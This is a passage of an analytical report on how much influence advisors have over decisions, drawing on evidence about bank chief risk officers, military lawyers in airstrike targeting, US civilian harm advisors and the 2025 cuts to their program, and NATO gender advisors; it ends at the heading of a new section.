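Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of its lasting culture. Between 1995 and 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's index was associated with 13% lower tail risk the next year, or about 4.1% instead of 4.7%. The comparison between banks had found a difference of only 5%. This is a little surprising, because if a cautious culture were the main source of confounding, removing it should have reduced the estimate.

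A bank could still suddenly become more cautious, for example after a new chief executive arrives, and both cut its risks and promote its risk officer. So the researchers also predicted each bank's index from the rise in the index at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, which a change at the bank itself could not have caused. The results were similar. This method works only if the rise at the other banks affected a bank's later risk solely through its own risk management. That is open to doubt, since a major banking law passed in 1999 and banks of similar size may have responded to it in similar ways.

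The index also mixes the risk officer's standing with the quality of the board's oversight. Ellul and Yerramilli separated them, using relative pay for the risk officer and the two committee items for the board. Higher pay was linked mainly to higher profits during the crisis, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans went mainly with an active and experienced board committee. When each company was compared with itself over time, neither measure had a significant link to tail risk on its own. Rank and pay may well matter, but these results are much weaker evidence for the power of a well-paid advisor than the headline result suggests.

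Other studies found similar links between risk managers' standing and results. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, which found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2012 study by Aebi and colleagues, which found higher stock returns in 2007 and 2008 at banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors, but no difference at banks that merely had a risk committee.

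*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argues that risk officers made banks more dangerous. Between 1995 and 2010, large US banks that appointed one went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives that later became notorious. The paper suggests two reasons. Risk officers arrived wanting to maximize profit for a given amount of risk, and other managers may have become less cautious once someone else was responsible for caution. In an American Sociological Association release, Pernell explains that risk officers came to see a bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money. They used derivatives to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed.

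The hedging explanation could also account for the pattern, since a bank about to expand its derivatives business has good reason to hire a risk officer first. But if Pernell is right, the finding shows that an advisor can influence an organization in a direction that the people who wanted the post did not intend.

### When the law requires a risk officer

If a law forces some organizations to appoint an advisor, which ones have an advisor no longer depends on how cautious or reckless they are. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, came close to creating such an experiment. The act and the rules that followed it required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had to make the change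 with banks that already complied, measuring risk mainly by how much a bank's share price fluctuated from day to day.

Risk fell sharply in both groups after the law passed, but by slightly more at the banks that already complied. For the committees, the difference between the groups was small and could easily be due to chance.

Risk at banks that had to appoint a risk officer rose relative to banks that already had one, by an amount equal to 23% of its typical level. However, only four banks had to appoint one, compared with 19 that already had one. Those 19 had also become riskier than the other four during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant.

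They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be alike in most respects except the legal duty, and again found no effect of the committee. They could not repeat this for risk officers because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reached the same conclusion. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the researchers extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis with different measures and comparison groups. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the rest.

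This design handles confounding better than any of the others, but it answers a narrower question. The banks that changed were those that had not wanted a risk officer or a committee, and they may have given the newcomers no power. Some banks may also have become bolder and others more cautious, so that the effects canceled out. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a risk officer had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured only whether one existed. The rules required the risk officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether this happened. They counted any executive with "risk" in their title as a risk officer.

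## Legal advisors in military targeting

Militaries don't assign lawyers to airstrikes at random, so most of the evidence on military legal advisors comes from interviews, lawyers' own accounts and strikes that went wrong. These sources describe the lawyers' authority and placement in detail, but give little indication of how many strikes would have gone differently without a lawyer. In 2025 the US Defense Department removed many of its advisors at once, including the most senior lawyers in the armed forces, which at first sight allows a comparison between decisions made with and without them.

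Article 82 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires legal advisors only "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level". Craig Jones, a political geographer, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021) that the article defines neither phrase.

Armies were slow to bring lawyers into targeting. In Vietnam, US officers kept lawyers out of the rooms where they made targeting decisions. That began to change after US troops killed more than 300 civilians at My Lai in 1968 and an Army investigation blamed the massacre partly on poor training in the laws of war. The Gulf War of 1990–91 was the first in which lawyers systematically vetted air targets. A former Israeli military lawyer told Jones that lawyers were unheard of in operational planning meetings in the 1990s, but that Israel's military now "cannot move without them".

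### How commanders approve a strike

US forces divide strikes by the time available. In deliberate targeting, staff plan attacks on known targets days, weeks or months ahead. In dynamic targeting, they react within hours or minutes to a target that has just appeared. Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, explains both from experience as a Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces between 2006 and 2016. (JAG, short for judge advocate general, is the usual US term for a military lawyer.)

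The steps are the same in both cases. The commander first sets the objectives of the campaign, which determine what is worth attacking. Analysts must then establish that a particular person, vehicle or building is a lawful military target, which the military calls positive identification. Specialists choose the weapon and the point of impact, and estimate how many civilians the strike is likely to harm. This collateral damage estimate uses intelligence and computer modeling, but does not account for people who unexpectedly walk past or explosives inside the target that also detonate. Finally, the commander weighs the expected harm against the military advantage and decides whether to strike.

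Self-defense strikes are a kind of dynamic strike with fewer restrictions. Troops under threat can call one in on the authority of the most senior person present, even where a general would normally have to approve the strike.

| Kind of strike | Time available | Who prepares it | Collateral damage estimate | Where the lawyer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Days to months | A targeting board at a regional command or air operations center | Formal | On the board |
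| Dynamic | Minutes to hours | A strike cell, a team on duty around the clock | Formal, but limited to the information at hand | In the cell |
| Self-defense | Often very little | The troops under threat | Often only a short version | In the operations center that coordinates the aircraft |

Huntley often contributed to positive identification just by asking questions, such as how recently analysts had collected their material and what connected the person to the enemy. The analysts' answers either confirmed their reasoning or exposed a gap in it. When specialists choose the weapon, the lawyer can ask whether another one would achieve the same objective with less harm. A strike may then go ahead in a different form, so counting only the strikes that lawyers stopped would miss part of their influence.

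A lawyer can also tell the commander that the strike needs approval from someone more senior. Huntley illustrates this with the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a commander wants to strike suicide bombers while a young girl is just outside their building. The lawyer says the decision belongs higher up the chain of command because of the likely harm to her. Under approval rules like this, some decisions go to a superior without the lawyer having to start a dispute with the commander.

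A lawyer who first hears about a target moments before the strike can do little of this, because most of the useful questions concern work the staff has already finished. Huntley therefore argues that lawyers must attend planning meetings and sit on the operations floor, and that a lawyer who waits in an office for questions has failed.

### Advice that works like permission

Huntley writes that a US military lawyer officially has no veto over a commander's targeting decision. According to the news site Hvylya, a former US commander told The Economist that the lawyer explains the consequences of a strike instead of forbidding it, and that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander".

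Jones found that the relationship is less clear in practice. Over about a decade, Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisors, commanders and other people with targeting experience, mostly from the United States and Israel. Lawyers from both countries repeatedly described commanders asking them "can we go ahead?", as if the lawyer could grant or refuse permission. One said legal advice had an "almost divine power" to make commanders hesitate or depart from their intuition.

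At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad during the war against Islamic State, a commander cleared many thousands of strikes with a team that included lawyers and air controllers. Each person whose approval was needed had a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorized the strike once every paddle showed green, sometimes within seconds. In effect the lawyers had to sign off, although they had no formal right to block a strike. Aghion and Tirole describe this gap between formal and real authority. Here the lawyers had real authority because the commander chose to wait for their approval.

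However, some of Jones's interviewees described advice that may have changed nothing. A senior US Air Force lawyer felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders came for moral absolution as well as legal advice. A commander who wants absolution has often already decided what to do. Another lawyer had advised on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone, but could not know how many would have turned out differently without that advice.

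For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), the US legal scholar Laura Dickinson interviewed US military lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan to learn which organizational conditions make them effective. Dickinson concluded that they are most effective when they work alongside the troops, are committed to the rules they apply, answer to their own hierarchy and can help bring about rewards or punishments. Working closely with a unit usually makes it harder to stay independent of it, as it does for safety professionals, but military lawyers partly manage both because they also belong to a separate legal corps. Dickinson's evidence, like much of Jones's, comes from lawyers judging their own profession.

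### Lawyers who arrive too late or not at all

Commanders largely decide how close to keep their lawyers. Some of the commanders Jones's interviewees had served kept a lawyer beside them or nearby around the clock, while others preferred to page one. In the Gulf War, a prominent air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell because of what Jones calls a "clash of personalities". Many lawyers told Jones that they had to get along with the staff and ask to attend meetings they had not been invited to.

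Sometimes the obstacle is distance. At the Al Udeid air base in Qatar, from which the US ran much of its air war in Iraq and Afghanistan, the lawyers' sleeping quarters were too far from the operations floor. The military moved them closer, so that a sleeping lawyer was a few minutes away.

Even a few minutes of legal review can be too long when a target has just appeared. Jones reports that about 85% of targets in the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, were dynamic, meaning they were not planned in advance. The lawyers Jones interviewed were confident about the intelligence on planned targets but often admitted serious gaps about dynamic ones. The lawyers therefore had the least time and information for the most common kind of strike. Human Rights Watch has found that time-sensitive strikes tend to kill more civilians than planned ones. That doesn't show that more legal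 advice would have saved lives, because the whole staff, including the people who identify the target, has less time and information in a dynamic strike.

A commander may reject even clear advice from a lawyer who is present. Jones documents a case in Afghanistan where the lawyer made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were there. The commander struck anyway. The vehicles were carrying civilians who had taken no part in the fighting.

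Units can also avoid the review by calling a strike self-defense. *Legal-ism Mission Creep* (Forst, 2026) reports that in March 2019, US aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, Syria, killing about 70 people, most of them civilians. The special operations unit that called in the strike claimed self-defense, as it had for more than 70% of its airstrikes by late 2018. An Air Force lawyer watching the drone feed flagged a possible war crime and later questioned whether the unit was systematically getting around the deliberate process. The warning went back to the unit, which assessed its own conduct and concluded that the strike was lawful. A lawyer's right to escalate a concern does little good if the people it is about get to review it.

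Huntley does not think a high share of self-defense strikes is suspicious in itself. Islamic State had no military bases and fought from among civilians, so planners could rarely identify targets in advance. US troops working beside local forces also often came under attack. Both explanations can be true, because a unit that is often in real danger also has more opportunities to stretch the definition of self-defense.

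### The commander's influence on the lawyer's career

US Army lawyers' promotions depend partly on the commanders they advise. Cohen explains in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) that when a lawyer advises a combat unit, a more senior lawyer assesses the lawyer's performance and the unit's commander, as "senior rater", judges the lawyer's potential. Cohen, an Army captain who was studying law at the time, argues that promotion boards give the commander's mark far more weight than anything else in the evaluation. Officers whose marks are too low eventually have to leave the Army.

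Commanders, who are also competing for promotion, want their lawyers to find a way to say yes. Cohen describes a lawyer woken in the night and brought to a room where more than a hundred people, who have spent months tracking one man, are waiting for the lawyer's approval. The lawyer thinks the man is too close to a building, but could justify a yes with some creativity, and knows that the commander will remember the answer when writing the lawyer's evaluation. The safety advisor in Morris's model has the same problem.

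A lawyer under pressure can ask a senior military lawyer for help, but commanders may regard this as going behind their backs. Many senior lawyers also advise a higher-ranking commander who evaluates them. Cohen proposes that only other military lawyers should evaluate lawyers who advise on combat. The Army has already made a similar change in its courts, where independent military prosecutors now decide, instead of commanders, whether to bring charges for sexual assault and some other serious crimes.

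Cohen makes a legal argument, and the scene in the operations room is fiction based on another lawyer's account and Cohen's own observations. The article contains no comparison between advice from lawyers whom commanders evaluate and advice from lawyers whom they don't, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The reform could also backfire if commanders came to treat their lawyers as outsiders, since Jones's interviews suggest that outsiders hear about fewer decisions. Fear of prosecution already gives commanders some reason to want honest advice, but mainly when they expect an investigation, and the Baghuz case shows that investigations can't be taken for granted.

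### Licensing force and crowding out judgment

Some critics say military lawyers license force as much as they restrain it. Many US officers came home from Vietnam believing that the laws of war had tied their hands. Military lawyers replied that many of the restrictions had been political, and ended up telling commanders that some actions the commanders had assumed were illegal were in fact lawful. *In good faith* (Jones, 2021) concludes that legal advisors can enable military violence as well as constrain it. Hearing "no legal objection" can also remove a commander's last doubts. One lawyer told Jones that legal support was a vital psychological part of getting people to kill on behalf of the state.

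Cohen's most extreme example comes from outside targeting. After the September 11 attacks, lawyers in the Justice and Defense Departments wrote legal justifications for torturing detainees.

This criticism complicates any attempt to measure influence. Suppose a lawyer reviews 100 proposed strikes, talks the commander out of five, and reassures the commander enough to approve five others that would have been rejected. The total number of strikes is the same as it would have been without the lawyer, so an analyst comparing totals would find no effect even though ten decisions had changed.

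Another criticism is that legal reasoning crowds out military judgment. Forst, an Army lawyer who advised commanders in Iraq, reviews a 2026 book by Doyle Hodges of the Naval War College, *The Rise of US Military Legalism*. Hodges argues that officers increasingly justify force by asking whether it fits a legal category instead of whether it is necessary, humane and honorable. In Hodges's view, a traditional commander at Baghuz would have asked whether the bombing was right given the civilians nearby, even if self-defense made it lawful. Hodges objects to legal reasoning only when it replaces professional ethics.

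If Hodges is right, lawyers have influence even when they are absent. US Marines in Beirut in the early 1980s had no lawyers with them, but their commanders explained their restraint by closely parsing the rules on self-defense. Hodges concedes that the restraint could equally have come from an older sense of honor. Forst finds the thesis convincing but the figures thin. For example, Hodges relies heavily on a 2007 survey that covered only the Navy for the growing number of military lawyers and the changing mix of their work.

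### Advisors on civilian harm

A strike can be lawful and still kill civilians because someone misread a video feed. According to Huntley, the main reviews of US airstrikes blamed missing or wrong information and staff who tended to fill the gaps with their own assumptions. A lawyer can question the intelligence but usually can't supply more of it.

The Defense Department created a separate kind of advisor for this purpose. In August 2021, a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. The following year the department adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response action plan. Joseph Votel, a former head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Fadel (2025) that the work had begun in Trump's first term, when Islamic State fighters were hiding among civilians.

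About 200 people worked on the program, according to a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica. Some were in a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon, and others joined the staffs of regional and special operations commanders. They were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, check that the no-strike list was up to date, and investigate reports of harm. Their work starts earlier than that of a lawyer who hears of a target only when it appears, so a commander with ten minutes to decide can use a map made months before.

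The best-documented example of their influence comes from the Joint Special Operations Command. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the center, said the command's leader, Admiral Frank Bradley, was "incredibly supportive" of the three-person team there, ordered reviews of past strikes that had killed civilians, and changed procedures because of the findings. But the changes are hard to verify from outside, and Bryant lost the job in the later cuts and became a public critic of the administration. Opponents of the program said that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

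### The 2025 dismissals and cuts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had called military lawyers "roadblocks", fired the military's top lawyers in February 2025, about a month after taking office. The dismissals show a limit of Cohen's proposal to have only senior lawyers evaluate other lawyers. Commanders would lose their power over the lawyers, but the defense secretary could still remove the most senior ones. A lawyer who noticed this might soften advice without leaving any record.

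At about the same time, Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut 65% of the civilian harm program's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the program, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Nine commanders chose the smallest cut, and the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options. Central Command's leaders asked to keep their full staff of 16, warning in a memo that cuts would make US strikes less efficient by increasing the "risk of target misidentification".

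This is better evidence than most testimonials because the commanders received the advice themselves, had no jobs in the program to protect, and were telling their superior something unwelcome. It shows that they thought the advisors improved targeting, but not which strikes the advisors had changed.

Official records confirm that the department then wound down the program. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated the action plan in a report dated May 13, 2026. According to Stars and Stripes' (2026) summary of the report, the department had made progress until early 2025, when two senior officials proposed major changes. Hegseth announced no decision on the proposals, but funding ended anyway. In May 2025, the department asked Congress for a repeal, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

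The size of the cuts is less certain. Many accounts say that about 90% of the staff are gone, but they do not rest on an official count. ProPublica attributed the figure to former personnel in March 2026, and The Economist relied on one official familiar with the cuts, according to Hvylya. Two letters from lawmakers add no independent confirmation. The senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026) says "more than 90 percent" but introduces the cuts with "reportedly", and a later letter from other lawmakers, published by the Office of Representative Crow, cites "public reporting".

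Accounts of the size of Central Command's team also differ. The best-sourced figure comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, who said the team was cut from ten people to one (The Intercept, 2026). The Economist put the team at a third of its former strength. Both may have been right at different times, because ProPublica reported that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the war with Iran. If the full staff was 16, as in the command's memo, a third would be about five people.

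Just Security reports that some commands lost their whole team and that the Center of Excellence shrank from nearly 40 people to seven. Congress still provided $11.6 million for the work in 2026. Rose and Allam report that by August 2026 the department was considering a partial restoration.

### Strikes before and after the cuts

The cuts came shortly before a sharp rise in reported harm. In April 2025, a US strike on a migrant detention center in Yemen killed at least 61 people. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 165 people, most of them children under 12, according to Iranian health officials. Several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably American. Hvylya, citing The Economist, says the Pentagon found a targeting mistake, but ProPublica reported in July that the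 Pentagon still described the case as under investigation.

A civilian harm advisor might have mattered in a case like the school. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013, and the advisors' job included checking the no-strike list against such maps. Former personnel told ProPublica that the program could have made a difference in Iran, and that planning for civilians would have started months earlier. But when ProPublica published its investigation in March, it was unclear whether the school was already on the list, so the failure may not have been an omission from the list.

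In the US campaign against alleged drug boats, the military killed survivors of one strike with a second one. Legal experts said such strikes could violate the laws of war. Bradley, a commander whom Bryant had considered a model for the civilian harm program, publicly defended the second strike. ProPublica's account does not include the advice Bradley's lawyers gave, so it doesn't show whether he overruled them, persuaded them or never heard an objection. In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, selects and strikes its targets. That evaluation may produce better evidence.

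The main problem with comparing harm before and after the cuts is that the number of strikes changed as well. Even before the war with Iran, the US had carried out more strikes since Trump's return than in all four years of Biden's presidency. ProPublica cites figures for Somalia from the think tank New America:

| | Strikes | Deaths, fighters and civilians together | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
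| 2024 | 21 | 189 | 9.0 |
| First year of Trump's second term | At least 125 | Up to 359 | At most 2.9 |

Total deaths nearly doubled, while deaths per strike fell by about two thirds. Neither change shows whether the cuts led to more or fewer deaths, because the military may have been attacking different targets with different weapons, and the figures don't separate civilians from fighters.

The leaders and their rules also changed at the same time. The administration let lower-ranking officers authorize lethal force and widened the range of permitted targets, according to current and former officials who spoke to ProPublica. Leaders who want fewer restrictions are likely both to dismiss advisors and to accept more civilian deaths, and they might have ignored the advisors had they stayed. The same confounding affects comparisons of careful and careless banks, except that here a single change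 of leadership affected nearly every command at once.

Cutting the advisors also made civilian harm harder to count, because the civilian harm staff helped find and investigate deaths. The military stopped paying for a database that tracks civilian harm, and in May 2026 the commander of the Iran war said that the US could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). Southern Command had no procedure for receiving reports of civilian casualties after the US attacked Venezuela in January 2026. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed in 2025, but that figure leaves out deaths from the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). A low official count after the cuts would therefore be weak evidence that few civilians were killed.

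Comparing commands would be more useful. Some lost every civilian harm advisor, while others kept one or later got a few back, so researchers could compare the change in civilian deaths per strike at each. They would need outsiders to count the deaths using the same method throughout, and would have to account for Central Command getting some of its advisors back because it was about to fight the largest war.

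## Gender advisors in military headquarters

A gender advisor points out how a plan will affect women and men differently, and how those differences could affect the operation. According to Wing Commander Jade Deveney, an Australian officer who advised the US-led coalition against Islamic State in 2020, the group used women as couriers and smugglers in Iraq and Syria. Women seemed less threatening and few guards were women, so they could pass through checkpoints unsearched. A planner who thought only about male fighters would miss this, while a gender advisor might recommend posting female searchers.

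Gender advisors say their advice has sometimes changed what troops do. *Agents of change?* (Bastick and Duncanson, 2018), a study of gender advisors in NATO and partner militaries, describes an advisor who had local women included in community consultations. The aim was to learn which roads the women used so that NATO forces could avoid those roads.

The gender advisor role grew out of UN Security Council Resolution 1325, adopted in 2000. That resolution and later ones form the Women, Peace and Security agenda, which asks states to protect women and girls in wartime and give women a larger part in preventing and ending wars. UN peacekeeping missions have had gender advisors since 2000, but they were traditionally civilians. Sweden deployed the first military gender advisors in a NATO operation in Afghanistan in 2008, and NATO made the role official in a directive the following year. Morrison's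 *Beyond Gender Advice* places this development in the context of NATO's shift after the Cold War from defending its own region to managing crises elsewhere. In 2016, 33 gender advisors were serving on NATO operations, and 87 other people did the job part-time in the missions in Afghanistan and Kosovo.

Gender advisors have little formal authority. Under the current directive (NATO, 2021), the advisor supports the commander, who keeps overall responsibility for applying the policy. Earlier research cited by Bastick and Duncanson found that lack of authority was one of the advisors' main problems.

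### Changes to operations and changes in attitudes

Almost everything known about gender advisors' influence comes from the advisors themselves. Bastick and Duncanson interviewed 11 people in 2015 and 2016 and held a workshop with ten more. Nineteen of the 21 were current or former gender advisors, 16 had served in Afghanistan, and 18 were women. The researchers promised anonymity because they thought advisors might not have spoken frankly to an earlier review, which NATO had commissioned from the body that led the advisors' training. They recruited participants through their own contacts and then those people's contacts, so advisors who had left the work in disappointment may be underrepresented.

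Deveney gives a first-person account in Grounded Curiosity's *Critical Success Factors to Operational Gender Mainstreaming*. The table lists the main changes that Deveney and the NATO advisors report.

| What changed | Kind of change | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation included women, to learn which roads to avoid | Operations | One NATO advisor |
| Analysts considered gender when studying intelligence, to reduce civilian harm from strikes | Operations | Some NATO advisors |
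| Advice on funding local projects without inflaming rivalries, which the advisor believed saved women's lives | Operations | One NATO advisor |
| The coalition's campaign plan and operational order covered gender | Written plans | Deveney |
| Colleagues put gender into planning documents or analyses on their own initiative | Written plans | Several NATO advisors |
| Colleagues came to see gender as relevant to their work | Attitudes | Many NATO advisors |

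The changes to operations matter most, but Bastick and Duncanson relied on the advisors' accounts of them and did not check these against orders or patrol records. The written plans are easier to verify, but a plan can mention gender without changing what any unit does. Changes in attitudes are the most common claim but the furthest from a decision. One advisor, asked how their own armed forces had put the policy into practice on an operation, said, "I don't have a single example." Anne Kesteloo's 2015 study of Dutch advisors, which Bastick and Duncanson cite, concluded that colleagues shunned them and that their effect was "minimal".

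No published study appears to have compared operations planned with a gender advisor to similar operations planned without one. None of the advisors Bastick and Duncanson spoke to judged their own progress by measured changes, such as less violence against women or a greater sense of safety in a community. The researchers acknowledge that showing an effect on local people would require a different method, such as an impact evaluation. A civil society panel that advises NATO has asked the alliance to carry out such assessments regularly.

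Newer studies cover more countries but still don't establish whether advisors change commanders' decisions. *Military gender advisors, organizational change, and transformational opportunities* (Gordon and Lee-Koo, 2025) draws on interviews with serving and former advisors and other people involved in the work across 21 countries. It found strong official support for the role, but also institutional habits, rooted in assumptions about women and armies, that undermine it. *The Role of Military Gender Advisers in UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Donnelly, Mensah and Parsons, 2026), an International Peace Institute paper, draws on interviews and a survey of advisors and part-time staff in UN missions. It found that leaders' support, professional background and resources all affect how effective an advisor is. People who do the job are well placed to describe what gets in their way, but they can't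 easily know what the commander would have decided without them.

Evidence about women peacekeepers doesn't show whether gender advisors change decisions either. *Gendered Impacts on Operational Effectiveness of UN Peace Operations*, published by the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security, draws on 78 interviews in three UN missions and reports that women's participation improves relations with local communities. But patrolling is a different job from advising a headquarters, and gender advisors may be men.

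Many of NATO's gender advisor posts were vacant when Bastick and Duncanson did their research, so researchers might be able to make a rough comparison between headquarters that had an advisor and those that did not. They would have to account for the likelihood that headquarters with vacant posts cared less about gender issues to begin with.

### Beside the commander or among the planners

NATO's directive has the gender advisor report to the commander and, where possible, puts the advisor's office in the command group, the commander's immediate staff. Advisors told Bastick and Duncanson that staff had refused to meet them, left them off invitation lists for meetings and denied them transport. An advisor with direct access can take such problems to the commander, who is those colleagues' superior. But if the commander disagrees with the advisor, direct access gives the advisor no one higher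 to appeal to.

George and colleagues consulted gender advisors in 2025. Those in the security sector said that gender more often becomes part of ordinary work when the advisor reports directly to the commander and also has ties to the mission and its planning.

Deveney argues that having the advisor report directly to the commander can backfire, because the commander has little time for each subject and the rest of the headquarters may come to see the advisor as a niche specialist whom they consult only to meet a requirement. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this argument, because a busy commander leaves much of the real authority with the people who write the plans. SecurityWomen's *WPS in Peacekeeping* (2026), which discusses a survey of staff at the UN's military affairs office, warns that gender will have little influence on peacekeeping as long as people treat it as an add-on, relevant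 mainly to community engagement.

The coalition against Islamic State put its gender advisor in the Strategy and Plans branch instead. That branch designs operations and combines the work of all the others, so the advisor could raise issues while plans were still being made. The branch's director was accountable for the advisor's work, which gave a senior officer a reason to care about it. The advisor then helped other teams handle gender within their own work. The civil-military team briefed on the difficulties facing women and children returning from displacement camps, and a strike specialist told Deveney about a gender issue he had spotted in a target's file. The chief of operational plans, unprompted, persuaded the higher headquarters that a gender-related risk to a mission deserved attention.

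Deveney deliberately wrote only two documents specifically about gender during the deployment and gave only one briefing on it, because staff could hear a separate gender briefing and then forget it. In a speech to senior officers at the end of the tour, the commanding general said that failing to include women in peace and security processes made it harder to address the causes of instability. The planning staff had added this point while Deveney was isolating with COVID. Deveney takes this as a sign that they had adopted the idea, but concedes that anyone can write good talking points.

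The case for this model rests mainly on Deveney's account of working under it as an advisor. Deveney also calls leaders' support the most critical factor in an advisor's success, and the director of this branch championed the subject, so an advisor beside an equally keen commander might have done just as well. The model is also hard to evaluate because a successful advisor's work becomes indistinguishable from everyone else's, and counting documents or recommendations would not distinguish Deveney from an advisor who had done almost nothing.

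Deveney's account leaves a further risk unresolved. An advisor in the planning branch works for the officer whose plans may need criticism, much like a safety professional who reports to the line manager. Deveney advises gender advisors to stay within the limits of the military mission because they lose credibility by going beyond it. This probably helps them be heard, but an advisor who follows the advice closely may be slow to object to the mission itself.

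A gender advisor can have both direct access to the commander and a place among the planners. NATO's 2012 directive called for both, and Deveney thinks the best model probably lies between the two. *Gender Perspectives and Military Effectiveness*, an article in the military journal *PRISM*, argues that the joint staff and combatant commands should be responsible for the reform because they are at the heart of the chain of command. It says that appointing gender advisors "will simply not cut it".

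### Rank, training and token status

Rank matters in military headquarters, and gender advisors often have little of it. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *We're Too Busy Fighting a War to Worry about Gender*, Lee-Koo, Gordon and two former practitioners explain that armed forces often appoint advisors from junior ranks, with little relevant experience and little or no handover from the previous advisor. Many also lack a career path in the field. Military lawyers, who are better established as advisors, have their own corps and senior officers to support them.

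Canada sends its gender advisors on a two-week course in Sweden, and several advisors thought their training was insufficient (Tait-Signal and Febbraro, 2024, *Integrating gender expertise into the Canadian Armed Forces*). Only some of the NATO advisors in Bastick and Duncanson's study had taken the official course. Those in the study who had served in Afghanistan felt "sent there blind", and many had little access to the Afghan women whose needs they were supposed to explain, because interpreters and transport were scarce. Poor preparation probably reduces advisors' influence as well as the quality of their advice, since in laboratory studies people give less weight to advice when they have reason to think the advisor is less competent.

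Many people do gender advisory work alongside another job. NATO's part-time gender staff, called focal points, report through their ordinary chain of command and stay in contact with the gender advisor. RESDAL, a Latin American defense research network, notes in its summary of the International Peace Institute paper that UN missions often give their advisors extra duties related to protection. A second role takes time, but George and colleagues report that some advisors find it raises their credibility if the people they work with see that role as more influential.

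Short deployments make any gains fragile. Donnelly and colleagues list short deployments among the persistent problems in UN missions. DCAF (2022), a Geneva center that studies how states govern their security forces, describes change in peacekeeping as temporary and dependent on personalities.

Tait-Signal and Febbraro examine a less obvious obstacle, token status. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter argued in 1977 that when one group heavily outnumbers another, members of the minority become symbols of their category. Others watch them closely and exaggerate their differences, and the minority members feel pressure to fit in. Men make up roughly 85% of the Canadian forces, and in 2023 women held 12 of the 138 most senior posts.

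Tait-Signal and Febbraro, of the Canadian defense department's research agency, combined two sets of interviews from 2017 to 2019, one including three current or former gender advisors and the other six. They conclude that the advisors struggled to have their expertise accepted as legitimate, and that they are more exposed to skepticism and derision than advisors on law or policy because they work for the military while challenging its culture. Some of the advisors were men, which suggests that working on gender can make a person stand out, as being a woman can. The study shows how token status can feel, but it draws on few interviews, all from one country, and does not test whether token status led commanders to reject more advice.

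Token status may make colleagues discount what an advisor says before hearing it. One NATO advisor thought colleagues assumed a gender advisor was there to "bang on about women's issues". As in Morris's model, even a correct warning can then make colleagues trust the advisor less, so the advisor may have to let smaller matters pass to be believed on larger ones.

### The argument from military usefulness

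NATO's 2009 directive justified attention to gender as a "force multiplier", something that makes troops more effective. Most of the advisors Bastick and Duncanson interviewed used the same argument with colleagues, although few gave it as their own reason for doing the job. Deveney thinks commanders will lose interest unless they can see how gender bears on the mission. Under the Crawford–Sobel model, this argument could work because a decision-maker has more reason to believe an advisor who seems to share their goals.

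Some feminist scholars object that justifying gender advice by its military usefulness abandons the purpose of the advisor's role. In their view, the Women, Peace and Security agenda should challenge war, and armies that use it to fight better gain legitimacy from it. In practice, an advisor who argues only from usefulness also has no argument left when protecting women brings no military benefit or hinders operations.

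Bastick and Duncanson report a case in which NATO's aims may have conflicted with women's safety. NATO forces in Afghanistan sought out influential local women as "key leaders", but one advisor recalled Afghan women saying that this attention had made things worse for them, because others thought they were adopting Western ideas. Some feared that they would be in much greater danger once NATO left.

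Most of the advisors saw no conflict between the two goals, and Bastick and Duncanson defend working for small improvements inside armies that will operate regardless. Better evidence of influence would not settle this dispute, because proof that gender advisors made NATO's operations more effective would satisfy supporters of the military argument but give opponents of NATO a stronger reason to object.

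### The end of the US program

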